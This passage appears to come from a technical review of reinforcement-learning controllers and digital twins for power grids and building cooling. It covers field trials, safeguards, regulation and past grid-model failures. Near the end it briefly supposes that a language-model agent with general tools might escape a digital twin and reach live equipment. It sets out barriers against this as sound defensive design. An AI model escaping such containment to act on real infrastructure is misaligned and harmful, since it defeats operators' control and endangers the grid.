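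Maloney and colleagues had fitted the water model to strokes of between one and four beats a second, so they put a program between the policy and the motor. The policy chooses the frequency, size and shape of a regular stroke, and the program produces that stroke with its frequency capped. In simulation, this kept 97 per cent of the power in the tail's motion below four beats a second, compared with 44 per cent for the unrestricted policy. Smoothing the motor commands instead kept 93 per cent of the power in that range when the fish swam forwards, but only 68 per cent when it swam backwards.

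The team then ran the restricted policy on the fish in an outdoor pool, with no further training.

| Test | Targets | Reached within 5 cm | Reached within 20 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | 22 | 11 | 13 |
| Disturbed, for example with a stick or stirred water | 8 | 5 | 7 |

The team placed the targets by hand, so these counts are not an unbiased success rate. The fish missed all four targets to the side and slightly behind it, apparently because it could not turn tightly enough, but it reached two almost directly behind it that were outside the range of its training.

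A scaling error set the real fish's limit at six beats a second instead of the planned four, making every commanded frequency 1.5 times too high. The measured stroke was about 1.3 beats a second, but only 62 per cent of the motion's power was below four beats a second. Correcting for the error raises this to 77 per cent, and the team could not explain the remaining 23 per cent. The simulated motor also bore little resemblance to the real one. The fish still worked reasonably well because it kept receiving its distance to the target and could correct its course.

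The experiment shows that an unrestricted search moved to a region where nobody had checked the simulator, and that a policy kept mostly out of that region could control a real machine. The team never ran the unrestricted policy on the real fish, and it says plainly that the experiment cannot settle whether the restriction made the transfer succeed. The comparison in simulation was also not fully controlled, because the team trained the policies with different models of the water and the motor.

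An operator could apply the same idea to a grid by allowing an agent only those switching actions and power levels for which the twin's predictions have been accurate. This would limit the agent's own contribution to the reality gap. But the operator can't restrict storms or equipment failures, which could push the grid outside the tested range even if the agent kept to its limits. A permanent restriction would also prevent the agent from producing the data needed to extend that range.

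### What one machine leaves out

Rigs expose faults that nobody thought to put in a simulator. The Vienna rig had delays that its model had to account for, and the fish had a wrongly scaled ceiling. OpenTwin's tests with real network software uncovered commands that had no effect even though the system reported success. More simulations of the same model would not have revealed any of these problems.

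Tests on a rig can also show that a particular controller works on particular equipment, but it takes many trials to show that failures are rare. Thirty starts without a violation rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only violation rates above about one in ten. Ruling out a rate above one in a thousand would take about 3,000 clean starts. Starting and stopping also wears out turbines, so engineers would have to count violations and inspect the machine for damage from the faster sequence.

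Size is another difficulty. According to calculations in the study of the 45-kilowatt pump turbine, response times would be 1.53 to 2.46 times longer on a 10-megawatt system, so a 3.92-second response could take up to 9.6 seconds. A rule with a fixed waiting time that works on a small rig could act too early on a full-sized machine, so engineers would have to recalibrate the twin and check the rules again.

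Even a test on a single full-sized machine would not show how a controller would perform on a grid. The Vienna controller manages the water, air and speed of one unit. A grid controller has to keep many lines within their limits and prepare for the loss of any component, while other operators and automatic devices respond to its actions. Engineers can stop a laboratory pump when a test goes wrong, but stopping a grid would cause the blackout they want to avoid.

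Controllers that are safe individually can also be unsafe when they act together. Suppose ten plants each start a 200-megawatt pump in response to the same fall in the electricity price. If a start takes five minutes, other power stations have to raise their output by 400 megawatts a minute to supply the pumps. If every plant adopts a start-up that takes 30 per cent less time, the required increase is 571 megawatts a minute. Each pump could stay within its own limits, and a test on one pump would not show whether the other power stations could keep up.

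## Use in working infrastructure and the conditions set for it

A program in a control room can calculate actions that nobody carries out, advise an operator who then decides, or send commands straight to the equipment. Reports call all three "deployment", but the model's predictions are tested only when an action is carried out on the equipment.

### A voltage controller in Jiangsu

In November 2019 a team installed a learned voltage controller in the control centre of Jiangsu Electric Power Company, part of the State Grid Corporation of China. *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* (Diao, Shi and colleagues, 2020) describes the prototype, which covered the high-voltage grid of one city, Zhangjiagang, with 45 substations, around 100 lines and five power plants. Every five minutes, the control centre's energy management system supplied a snapshot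 of the grid, and the agent then chose a target voltage for each plant in less than 20 milliseconds. Its task was to reduce energy losses while keeping line flows within their limits and voltages between 0.97 and 1.07 times the nominal value.

The agent learned by trial and error on a power-flow program of the kind operators use. Some training runs used only recorded snapshots, and another started from the best of those runs and continued with new snapshots. The team kept three runs going at once, updated them twice a week and used whichever agent performed best. This kept the policy current as demand changed, but the paper doesn't describe any correction to the electrical properties of the lines in the model.

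Between 3 December 2019 and 13 January 2020 the team collected 7,249 snapshots. The agent found valid settings for 99.41 per cent of them and reduced losses by an average of 3.6 per cent. In 1,019 snapshots a voltage was outside its limits. The agent's settings removed the problem in 1,014 of these and reduced it in the other five.

These results come from power-flow calculations, which Diao and colleagues describe as numerical simulations on real snapshots. They also mention a separate closed-loop pilot, then under way, in which an agent's commands would switch capacitors and reactors in a small zone, but the team does not appear to have published its results. Shi and Wang (2019) describe a more cautious arrangement in *Grid Mind*, an earlier presentation from the same line of research. The agent suggests an action together with its expected effect, and a supervisor verifies it before anyone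 applies it to the grid. Shi and Wang expect an assistant for operators in the medium term and automatic operation only in the long term.

If nobody applied the agent's settings, each new snapshot reflected only the operators' decisions. The agent's actions then had no effect on the data used to retrain it, so the prototype could not show what happens when they do. The stated limits also leave out the N-1 criterion. A new snapshot arrived only every five minutes, so the agent's speed is useful mainly for leaving nearly all of that time to check the action.

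The separate test of the trained agent is weaker evidence than its size suggests. The team added two more copies of each snapshot, shuffled the full set and set aside 20 per cent for testing. If the copies were exact and the team split the data after shuffling, about 96 per cent of the test snapshots also had a copy in the training data.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2020) avoided these copies in a follow-up, *Rethink AI-based Power Grid Control*, which used 10,433 Jiangsu snapshots from January to March 2020. They again tested the agents on a power-flow program. The table shows the policies' results on 1,000 test cases, each starting with a limit already broken.

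| Policy | Cases left unsolved | Average tries per case |
|---|---|---|
| Random settings | 13 | 12.0 |
| Learning agent, with some randomness | 16 | 2.9 |
| Learning agent, always its preferred setting | 22 | 1.0 |
| Network trained to copy successful random settings | 21 | 1.0 |

Random search left the fewest cases unsolved because it could try up to 1,000 settings on each case. The failed tries did no harm in the power-flow program, but on the real grid each one would have changed the voltages. An operator with an accurate model could therefore try random settings in the model and apply only the one that worked to the grid. The learned policies' only advantage in this test was speed. If the model were inaccurate, both random search and the learned policies could choose settings that fail on the grid.

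The team split the snapshots at random, so the agents trained on snapshots taken only minutes away from those in the test. The test is therefore a poor guide to how the agents would perform in another season or after changes to the grid.

### From advice to control in Google's data centres

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a learned system that recommended cooling settings to operators at Google's data centres from 2016. The operators decided whether to apply them. They learned some new practices from the system, such as spreading the cooling load over more equipment, but said that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. By August 2018 the system was controlling the cooling in several data centres directly.

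Every five minutes, a program in the cloud receives readings from thousands of sensors in a data centre. Neural networks predict how different settings would affect energy use and temperature, and the program picks the settings predicted to use the least energy while staying within the safety limits. It rules out actions when confidence in their predicted effects is low. The data centre's own control system then checks the commands against a second set of limits before carrying them out.

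If the AI program breaks a safety limit, the plant automatically returns to its ordinary rule-based controller, with a gradual handover to avoid sudden changes. Operators can also switch to that controller at any time. Google confined the program to a narrower operating range as well, accepting smaller savings as a result.

The second check can stop a command that is outside the limits, but not necessarily a permitted command that has an unexpected effect, which monitoring has to detect afterwards. This delay is tolerable in cooling if temperatures rise slowly enough for the ordinary controller to recover, but on a power grid, the first sign of a bad command could be a line disconnecting.

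According to Gamble and Gao, the improvement in cooling efficiency grew from 12 per cent at launch to around 30 per cent nine months later. They measured it against the data centres' past performance, with no concurrent control group, so weather, computing load and maintenance could account for part of the change. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that critics also faulted an earlier figure, the advisory system's reported 40 per cent cut in cooling energy, for its lack of peer review and reproducibility.

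It is not settled whether the system counts as reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) declines to include it without a public primary source showing that the controller was more than predictive control, in which a program forecasts the results of its options and picks the best. A later paper from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, says the data centres used an algorithm similar to the one it tested in commercial buildings, and calls that algorithm reinforcement learning. Gamble and Gao do not say whether the system ever tried uncertain actions on purpose, which matters more for safety.

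### Exploration in occupied buildings

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that directly controlled the cooling plants at a university and at a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The team worked with Trane Technologies, which supplies building management systems. They had no accurate simulator of the plants, so the agent had to learn from the buildings themselves. The experiment shows what exploration on live equipment involves when there is no digital twin in which the agent can make its mistakes.

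Every five minutes, the agent generates up to 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfy fixed rules, such as the permitted range of each temperature setting. Ten neural networks predict the energy use over the next 15 minutes and the readings that have to stay within limits. The agent keeps only those combinations for which

average prediction + standard deviation of the ten predictions ≤ limit

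or the equivalent for a lower limit. Suppose the water may not be warmer than 45°F. A combination with a prediction of 44.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3 passes, while one with the same prediction and a standard deviation of 0.8 fails.

In 95 per cent of decisions, the agent takes the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty for uncertainty. In the other 5 per cent, or about 14 of its 288 decisions a day, it explores by choosing at random among the remaining combinations, favouring those with low predicted energy use and high uncertainty.

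The margin of one standard deviation is thin. If prediction errors follow a normal distribution and the networks' disagreement measures them correctly, a combination that barely passes has a 16 per cent chance of breaking the limit. The networks also learn from the same data, so they can all make the same error. Luo and colleagues allowed small violations of the predicted limits because they found it impossible to guarantee compliance.

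The team did not let the agent make decisions with slow consequences. To prevent wear, a chiller (a machine that cools the water) could switch on and off only once in two hours, a period far longer than the agent's 15-minute horizon. A hand-written rule therefore set how many chillers ran. The agent also did not control the order in which they started, which affected the plant for weeks.

Feedback also hid some of the system's parameters in the buildings. The ordinary controller followed fixed rules, so many settings varied little in its records. Luo and colleagues found that networks trained on those records often ignored the settings and predicted energy use from the other readings alone. One remedy was to train only on data collected while the agent was in control, although the ordinary controller had produced about ten times as much.

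To catch this fault before deployment, the team wrote several dozen tests of cause and effect. At one plant, for example, running two chillers uses more energy than running one when the building needs little cooling, and less when it needs a lot. A model had to predict such changes correctly. The combined result of these tests became the main criterion for deploying a new model, and the team sometimes accepted a higher average prediction error to get a better test result. Engineers could test a digital twin in the same way, by checking its response to each type of action the agent can take.

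Such tests need repeating because the agent can learn to rely on a sensor error that is later corrected. At one site, the temperature sensor in a chiller read 2°F higher than the main sensor used to measure compliance. The agent learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which produced water at the permitted 45°F and saved energy. If a technician corrected the chiller's sensor, the same setting would produce water 2°F too warm until the agent adapted. The team observed sudden jumps in readings after recalibration elsewhere in its data.

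The building management system could modify the agent's actions or return control to the ordinary controller. It returned control automatically if the agent broke a limit by more than a set tolerance or found no permissible action. Engineers at either company could also remove the agent, and a person at Trane had to turn a switch to let it resume.

Writing down the limits was difficult. The managers had never had to express them mathematically, and the final list contained 59 limits on actions and 24 on readings. Some combinations left the agent with no permissible action. Others forbade actions that the ordinary controller was taking, and the team relaxed them after discussions with Trane. Engineers who supply a safety filter for a grid could face the same problem, since operators may know of exceptions that aren't in any rule book.

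The evaluation was much stronger than Google's. For about three months at each site, the agent and the ordinary controller ran the plant on alternate days. Luo and colleagues discarded the first two hours after every handover and compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The agent used 9 per cent less energy at the university and 13 per cent less at the mixed-use building. Trane had retuned the ordinary controller beforehand, so savings over a typical plant might be larger.

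The agent saved less in hot weather and under heavy load, when the equipment had little spare capacity and a mistake would matter most. It kept most readings within their limits about as often as the ordinary controller did. Some limits were so tight that both controllers broke them. The team could not say how much each safeguard contributed, because testing them separately would have required many more months.

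### Recent trials with a twin

Later field results from data centres involve less exploration on live equipment. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* cites a 2025 study by Zhan and colleagues, who reported energy savings of 14 to 21 per cent in a working data centre. Their agent used offline reinforcement learning, which avoids trial and error during training by learning from existing records. Those records need enough variety, which the ordinary controllers in Luo's buildings did not produce.

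*Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the full arrangement of agent, twin and physical system. The team, from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore and the Chinese company Alibaba, built a twin of a real data-centre cooling system from physical equations and learned models, and updates it with live measurements. Several kinds of agent train on the twin, which predicts how each candidate policy would perform, and an expert verifies the result. In case studies on the real system, the method saved up to 4.09 per cent of energy compared with conventional control, without breaching the service agreements.

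The expert's check helps catch actions that look wrong to someone who knows the plant, but it is less effective against errors in the digital twin, because those errors also affect the forecasts the expert sees.

The percentages from these projects don't rank the methods, because each has a different baseline.

| System | What happened to the agent's actions | Comparison | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
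| Jiangsu grid, 2019–2020 | A power-flow program calculated their effects | Same snapshot before the action | 3.6% lower line losses |
| Google data centres, 2018 | The local control system checked and applied them | Past performance | About 30% better cooling efficiency |
| University cooling plant | The building management system checked and applied them | Retuned ordinary controller on alternate days | 9% less energy |
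| Mixed-use building | As at the university | As at the university | 13% less energy |
| DCVerse | An expert verified the policies | Conventional control | Up to 4.09% less energy |

A high percentage of energy saved may also reflect a poor baseline or a mild season. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) notes that research on predictive models seldom connects a forecast's accuracy to the energy it actually saves.

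### Conditions for letting an agent act

*LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid cooling in data centres, proposes several stages between training an agent and giving it control. Engineers would first train the agent and check its safety on a digital twin, then test both the agent and the twin's predictions on a smaller physical rig. Next, in shadow mode, the agent would receive live data from a real data centre, and its decisions would be logged but not carried out. The agent would gradually gain control only after that stage.

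The rig stage makes validating the twin a condition of going further, though a rig can't confirm every property of a full-sized plant. Shadow mode reveals missing data, slow calculations and strange recommendations at no risk to the equipment, but not how the plant would respond to those recommendations. It also tests the agent only in situations that the existing controller brings about.

Human approval is another condition. AI4REALNET, a European research project on electricity grids, railways and air traffic, studies both AI that advises human operators and AI that acts under their supervision. Approval lets an operator refuse an action, but it doesn't validate the model on which the agent trained. Google's experience suggests that approving every action may become a burden, and a tired operator may start to approve recommendations by habit. Zhang and colleagues also cite industry surveys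 in which the share of respondents confident in AI-based decisions in data centres fell from 76 per cent in 2022 to 58 per cent in 2024.

In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and partner agencies in several countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the hardware and software that control physical equipment. The document advises operators to keep humans involved in decisions, test AI models continuously and make sure that systems can fail safely. As guidance, it doesn't oblige operators to validate a digital twin, and testing the agent's model is a different task from testing the twin.

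The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) imposes legal duties on high-risk AI systems, including those intended as safety components in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Safety components include parts that perform a safety function and parts whose failure would endanger people or property. A learned filter that blocks overloads would probably qualify, but an agent that only reduces energy losses might not, unless its failure could cause such harm.

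For high-risk systems, the EU AI Act requires risk management, testing, technical documentation and human oversight, including the ability to override or stop the system. Developers of systems that keep learning in use must reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. Training data must be relevant and sufficiently representative, a requirement that could extend to data generated by a twin. But the Act sets no specific test of a simulator's accuracy, and developers of high-risk infrastructure systems can generally assess their own compliance. As adopted, the Act applied these duties from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for infrastructure systems to 2 December 2027 at the latest.

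### What field reports leave out

Of the live projects described here with published details, only the tests in commercial buildings alternated the agent with an ordinary controller. An operator can't run two controllers on the same national grid at once, but could alternate them in one zone, as Luo's team did with its cooling plants. Even then, the agent's actions might affect neighbouring zones or carry over into the next day, so discarding two hours of data after each handover might not be enough.

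Reports of near misses are harder to find than reports of savings. Google describes eight safety mechanisms but does not report how often any of them intervened. Luo and colleagues mention that the building's system sometimes removed their agent, but give no count. To tell whether a plant stayed within its limits because the agent chose well or because the fallback often intervened, an operator would need the number of blocked commands, automatic handovers and manual removals, along with the number of decisions the agent made.

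The Jiangsu test ran for 42 days, long enough for 12,096 snapshots at five-minute intervals, but the team reported on only 7,249, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The training method uses only snapshots for which the power-flow calculation reached a solution. That calculation can fail because of bad data or because the grid is under unusual stress. If the missing snapshots include stressed conditions, the 99.41 per cent figure overstates how well the agent would do when operators most need help.

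Trials that failed or stopped early may never be published, and reports of successful systems usually come from the people who built them. The closed-loop pilot in Jiangsu may have failed, succeeded without being published, or never started. An operator considering a similar trial would draw a different lesson from each of these.

Short trials also can't measure how often rare failures happen. An agent that runs the system on alternate days for three months is in control for about 45 days. Even if it caused no serious incidents, operators could be 95 per cent confident only that the rate is below about one incident per 15 days of control.

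## Recorded failures of grid models and test environments

Short trials seldom include rare failures, but after a large blackout, engineers can simulate it on the model that planners had trusted and compare the result with recordings of the event. No learning agent caused the grid failures described here, but they are relevant because an agent would train on the same kinds of model and would learn to treat an action as safe if it had no bad consequences in the model.

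### The western blackout of 1996

On 10 August 1996, the grid of western North America broke into four parts and 7.49 million customers lost power. In *Model Validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC System Outage* (1999), Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt replayed the event in simulation. All three worked at the Bonneville Power Administration (BPA), a federal agency that runs much of the transmission grid in the Pacific Northwest.

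That afternoon the Northwest was sending large amounts of power south to California, with two major lines and a transformer already out of service. At 15:42 a line carrying 1,300 megawatts sagged too close to a tree and disconnected. Its power moved to other lines, some of which reached 115 per cent of their thermal limits. Five minutes later two of these smaller lines failed, and faulty protection equipment began to disconnect the 13 generators of the McNary hydroelectric plant. Power then began swinging between north and south about once every four seconds. The swings grew, and the lines between Oregon and California disconnected 75 seconds after the first generator did.

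The team first ran this sequence on the standard planning model, built from data that individual utilities had supplied. In the simulation, the swings died away, voltages held up, and frequency fell only 60 per cent as far as it had in reality.

The damping ratio ζ measures how quickly such swings fade. Each full swing is about

e^(−2πζ)

times the size of the one before. In a discussion printed with the paper, engineers from Powertech Labs put the damping in the standard model at 8.1 per cent, so each swing is 0.60 times the size of the last. Just before the break-up the recorded damping was −7.6 per cent, which makes each swing 1.6 times the size of the last. After three swings, or about 14 seconds, a swing of 100 megawatts would have shrunk to 22 in the model and grown to about 420 on the real grid.

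To reproduce the recordings, Kosterev and colleagues had to change five parts of the model:

| Part of the grid | Standard model | Corrected model |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-current line to Los Angeles | Two terminals, very simple controls | Four terminals, detailed controls |
| Automatic control that raises generation after a loss | Left out | Included at three hydro plants |
| Large steam power stations | Raise output when frequency falls | Do not respond in the first minutes |
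| Voltage controls at hydro plants on the lower Columbia River | Left out | Included |
| Demand in the Northwest and Canada | Draws the same current at any voltage | Includes motors, for air conditioning and irrigation |

With these changes, the simulated damping just before the break-up was −6.4 per cent, close to the recorded value. But the team made the last change because the simulation still had too much damping after the first four, so the match is partly due to fitting. Powertech's engineers also reproduced the growing swings, mainly by changing how demand responds to voltage, and without modelling motors. Kosterev and colleagues objected that these changes ignored what the demand consisted of, and warned that a model that fits one condition well may fit others poorly.

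The two models led to different remedies. BPA's engineers calculated that extra capacitors at a few sites could have prevented the outage. Powertech's engineers calculated that the grid would have become unstable even with much healthier voltages, and that retuning the stabilisers at three power stations in Southern California would have stopped the swings. An agent would have learned a different policy from each model, and the recordings of that one afternoon were not enough to determine which policy was right.

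As far as swings were concerned, an agent trained on the standard model would have had no reason to avoid heavy transfers to California with several lines out, and a safety filter using that model would have approved them. A power-flow calculation can reveal the overloads on the smaller lines, so an agent with a limit on line loading might have cut the transfers and avoided the blackout without having learned anything about swings. It could not have learned about them in Grid2Op, which calculates one steady state every five minutes.

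There was a warning in the measurements taken that day. John Hauer of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, another contributor to the discussion, listed the recorded damping of the same north–south swing as 8.4 per cent in the morning, 3.7 per cent after a line failed shortly before 15:00, and 3.5 per cent after the line failure at 15:42. He added that a working group had reported almost all of the model's faults some years earlier. Kosterev and colleagues replied that the industry had approved such recommendations but had not carried them out.

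Because the model of the direct-current line was inadequate, planners first reduced permitted transfers by 150 megawatts for the summer of 1997. The western utilities also began to test their power stations. According to *Model Validation Using Synchrophasor Data* (2015), the new rules required baseline tests with updates every five years, and the results went directly into the models. BPA also started a probing project, in which an operator makes a step change in the current on the direct-current line and a program measures how quickly the resulting swings fade. This checks the property that the model had got wrong without using the model.

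Grid models need repeated correction. Allen and Kosterev (2013), in *Use of PMUs for System Model Validation*, warn that models drift from the real grid as new equipment and new kinds of demand appear, and that several discrepancies, each too small to matter, can add up to a significant one.

### Solar plants that misread the frequency

The next case involved solar equipment, which hardly existed on the grid in 1996. On 16 August 2016, the Blue Cut fire in Southern California caused 15 short circuits on transmission lines. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes and enforces the continent's reliability standards, describes the worst of them in its *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017). Protection equipment cleared this short circuit in about 42 milliseconds, as it should. Every solar plant stayed connected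 to the grid, but the plants' output fell by 1,178 megawatts.

The largest part of the lost generation, about 700 megawatts, came from inverters that miscalculated the grid's frequency. The short circuit distorted the voltage wave, which led the inverters to calculate a frequency below 57 hertz and shut down within 10 milliseconds. The true frequency never fell below 59.87 hertz, and it fell that far only because so much generation had stopped. About 450 megawatts more came from inverters designed to pause when voltage falls below 90 per cent of nominal. About 100 megawatts shut down for reasons the manufacturers were still investigating.

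A misunderstanding of a NERC standard contributed to the shutdowns. The standard defined a range of frequencies within which plants had to stay connected, and an accompanying table listed "instantaneous trip" for 57 hertz and below. Manufacturers thought inverters had to shut down outside the range, but the standard was only meant to allow it.

Routine measurements could not have corrected a model of these inverters. The regional utility sampled solar output about once every four seconds, an interval long enough to miss the whole short circuit. A twin updated with these samples would have shown the loss of power but not its cause. The manufacturers found the cause by playing high-speed recordings of the voltage back into their inverters. Once the utility and the grid operator knew what to look for, they counted 11 such events up to May 2017.

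An N-1 check, which tests whether a grid can withstand the loss of any one component, would have wrongly shown the grid to be safe if the model left out the solar power lost during a short circuit. Suppose a region imports 3,000 megawatts over lines that can safely carry 3,600 after the loss of any one of them (both figures are invented). In the twin, a short circuit removes one line and imports stay at 3,000 megawatts. On the real grid, it also stops 1,178 megawatts of solar power. If imports replace all of it, they rise to 4,178 megawatts, 16 per cent over the limit. An agent rewarded for using cheap imports in this twin would learn to leave too little spare capacity on the lines, and no overload would reveal the error until the first short circuit on a sunny day.

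Investigators then simulated what a similar fault could do with more solar power on the grid. They found that voltages might fall below 90 per cent of normal at solar plants producing about 7,200 megawatts. If all of these plants shut down instead of pausing, frequency would fall to about 59.4 hertz, low enough for automatic systems to start cutting off customers. NERC called this an unlikely worst case. The simulations left out the misread frequency because the software could not represent it. The investigators assumed that new inverter settings, which would delay shutdown by several seconds, would solve the problem.

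The new settings did not end such events across the industry. *Inverter-Based Resource Disturbances in the Western Interconnection*, from WECC, the body responsible for reliability in the western grid, lists a short circuit in March 2024 after which the grid lost 1,046 megawatts of solar and wind power. According to the *IBRWG Meeting Minutes* (2026) of ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, no such event in Texas reached 500 megawatts in 2025, but wrong frequency measurements during faults still kept some turbines and inverters from working properly.

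### Settings in the field and settings in the model

In 2024 NERC asked the owners of inverter-based plants, such as solar and wind farms and batteries, for their actual control settings. NERC (2025) compared the answers for 150 plants with the owners' model files and with the shared model of the whole grid that planners use. The table shows how often the values matched.

| Setting | Owner's model file matches field setting | Shared grid model matches field setting |
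|---|---|---|
| Whether the plant responds to frequency at all | 87% | 87% |
| How strongly it cuts output when frequency is high | 40% | 30% |
| Low voltage at which it changes its behaviour | 38% | 27% |
| High voltage at which it changes its behaviour | 52% | 37% |

The models usually had the right functions enabled but used the wrong values for them. The table does not give the size of the errors, and a slight difference counts the same as a large one. Some of the reported field settings may also be wrong, since many owners had to ask manufacturers or consultants for their own plants' settings. This uncertainty is also a problem for engineers who need those settings to build a twin.

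An agent would learn most from the voltage settings. If a plant changes its behaviour at 90 per cent of nominal voltage but the twin puts the threshold at 85, the agent can let voltage dip to 87 per cent in training and see the plant carry on as normal. On the real grid, the same dip could change the plant's output when the grid needs it. Errors from plants in the region with the same wrong setting would add up, whereas those from random line faults in the model partly averaged out in Shi and colleagues' experiment.

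By May 2025 NERC had analysed major events since 2016 with a combined unexpected loss of more than 15,000 megawatts. NERC's *Essential Actions to Industry Inverter-Based Resource Performance and Modeling* (2025) states that planning studies had not predicted these events and that NERC's own studies could not reproduce them afterwards. This is stronger evidence against the models than the survey's findings about paperwork, because it concerns how the plants behaved.

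The same alert urges owners to check that a firmware update has not reset a plant's controls to factory values. Such a reset can suddenly make a well-calibrated twin inaccurate, and the operator may not notice until the next disturbance. Plant owners and planners had to acknowledge the alert and report on their progress, but they face no penalty for ignoring its advice.

### How often a model has to be checked

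Binding rules followed in February 2026, when the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approved a new set of NERC standards. FERC's *Order Approving Inverter-Based Resources and Generators Modeling Reliability Standards* (2026) distinguishes validation, which compares simulation results with measurements, from verification, which confirms from documents that a model's structure and values represent the equipment and its settings.

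Reproducing a recorded event and describing the grid accurately are separate checks, and a model can pass one and fail the other. Powertech's model reproduced the 1996 swings, but it used a description of demand that BPA's engineers considered unrealistic. A model of a solar plant from 2016 could have had every documented setting right and still missed the shutdowns, because the software could not simulate a misread frequency.

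The standards require planners to compare their model with the grid's actual behaviour at least once every 24 calendar months, both for steady power flows and for the response to a local disturbance. Texas RE, which oversees compliance in Texas, lists an interval of ten calendar years for individual power stations that had already submitted models under the previous rules, while many newer plants have until April 2029 to comply for the first time. ERCOT's own rules are stricter about changes, and require an owner who changes a setting in the field to submit an updated model within 30 days.

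These intervals suit people who plan a grid years ahead and add margins. An agent that acts every five minutes would make about 210,000 decisions in 24 months and more than a million in ten years. Even in the 30 days in Texas, it could make 8,640 decisions on an outdated model. New measurements correct the state of a control-room twin every few minutes, but they reveal little about how a plant will behave in a fault. An operator who lets an agent act would need to repeat the checks after each disturbance and each change of settings, and return control to the baseline policy until they are complete.

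### The Iberian blackout and its missing records

According to ENTSO-E, the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal was the first in continental Europe in which generators disconnected one after another while voltages rose. The final report of March 2026 names the inability to control high voltage as a "key" factor (The Citizen, *‘Perfect storm’ behind 2025 Iberia blackout*, 2026).

The voltage problem arose partly because plants did not do what they were supposed to do. Power stations help hold voltage steady by supplying or absorbing reactive power, which moves back and forth between equipment without doing useful work. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reproduces an example from the panel's first report (October 2025) in which a plant's reactive power differed from the amount requested.

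The panel also had significant difficulty getting good data from several distribution and generating companies, and some information from Spain was still missing when it wrote its first report. Some losses of generation remained unexplained at that stage (Insurance Journal, 2025). Even in its final report, the panel could not fully reconstruct the oscillations in the minutes before the blackout, because too few sites had synchronised measuring devices, according to Digital Substation. The panel's recommendations include better monitoring and data exchange (ENTSO-E, 2026).

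These findings concern measurements and plant behaviour. Engineers who tried to calibrate a twin to those minutes would lack some of the data needed to check it, and could mistake a gap in the record for a good fit. Unlike the 1996 study, the findings do not establish that a planning model predicted a stable grid where the real one failed.

An agent can learn to treat an unsafe voltage as safe if its twin overestimates how much reactive power plants will absorb. In a hypothetical grid with an upper limit of 420 kilovolts, the voltage is 415. The agent asks nearby plants to absorb reactive power, and the twin predicts that this will lower the voltage by 5 kilovolts. A disturbance then raises it by 8, to 418, so the agent learns that 415 is a safe starting point. If the real plants deliver only 40 per cent of what the agent requests, the voltage falls by only 2 kilovolts, and the same disturbance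 raises it to 421. Generators may then disconnect to avoid damage, and each disconnection raises the voltage further if the generator was absorbing reactive power.

An agent with no voltage limit, as in *RL2Grid*, could do worse. Such an agent would treat the state with the lowest line loadings as the safest. High-voltage lines tend to raise voltage when they carry little current, so that state may be the most exposed to a voltage rise.

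### Keeping the twin apart from the live controls

An accurate twin can still be dangerous if actions meant for it reach real equipment. In OpenTwin's tests, some commands that should have taken effect did not. A command that took effect when it should not have would be worse, because an agent exploring on the twin could then open a real breaker.

Engineers therefore need to put a barrier the agent cannot cross between the twin and the live controls. This is harder for a twin than for an ordinary simulator because a twin needs live data. Engineers can bring measurements in through a link that physically carries data in only one direction. The computers used for training should have no network route to the live controls and hold no passwords for them. Once a policy passes its tests, a separate system can send the policy's commands to the grid.

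The necessary strength of the barrier depends on what the agent can do. An agent built on a language model and given general tools, such as a web browser, might find a way out of the twin that engineers had overlooked. A typical grid agent chooses from a fixed list of breaker positions and power levels. It can't write code or open an account, and its training doesn't reward looking for a way out.

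The more likely fault with a grid agent is a mistake by its engineers. A command to open a breaker may have the same form on the twin and on the grid, so one wrong address in a configuration file could send exploratory actions to real breakers. The agent would keep exploring because its inputs would look much the same. Engineers can check for this before training by sending a command from the training computer to an out-of-service breaker and confirming at the breaker that nothing arrives.
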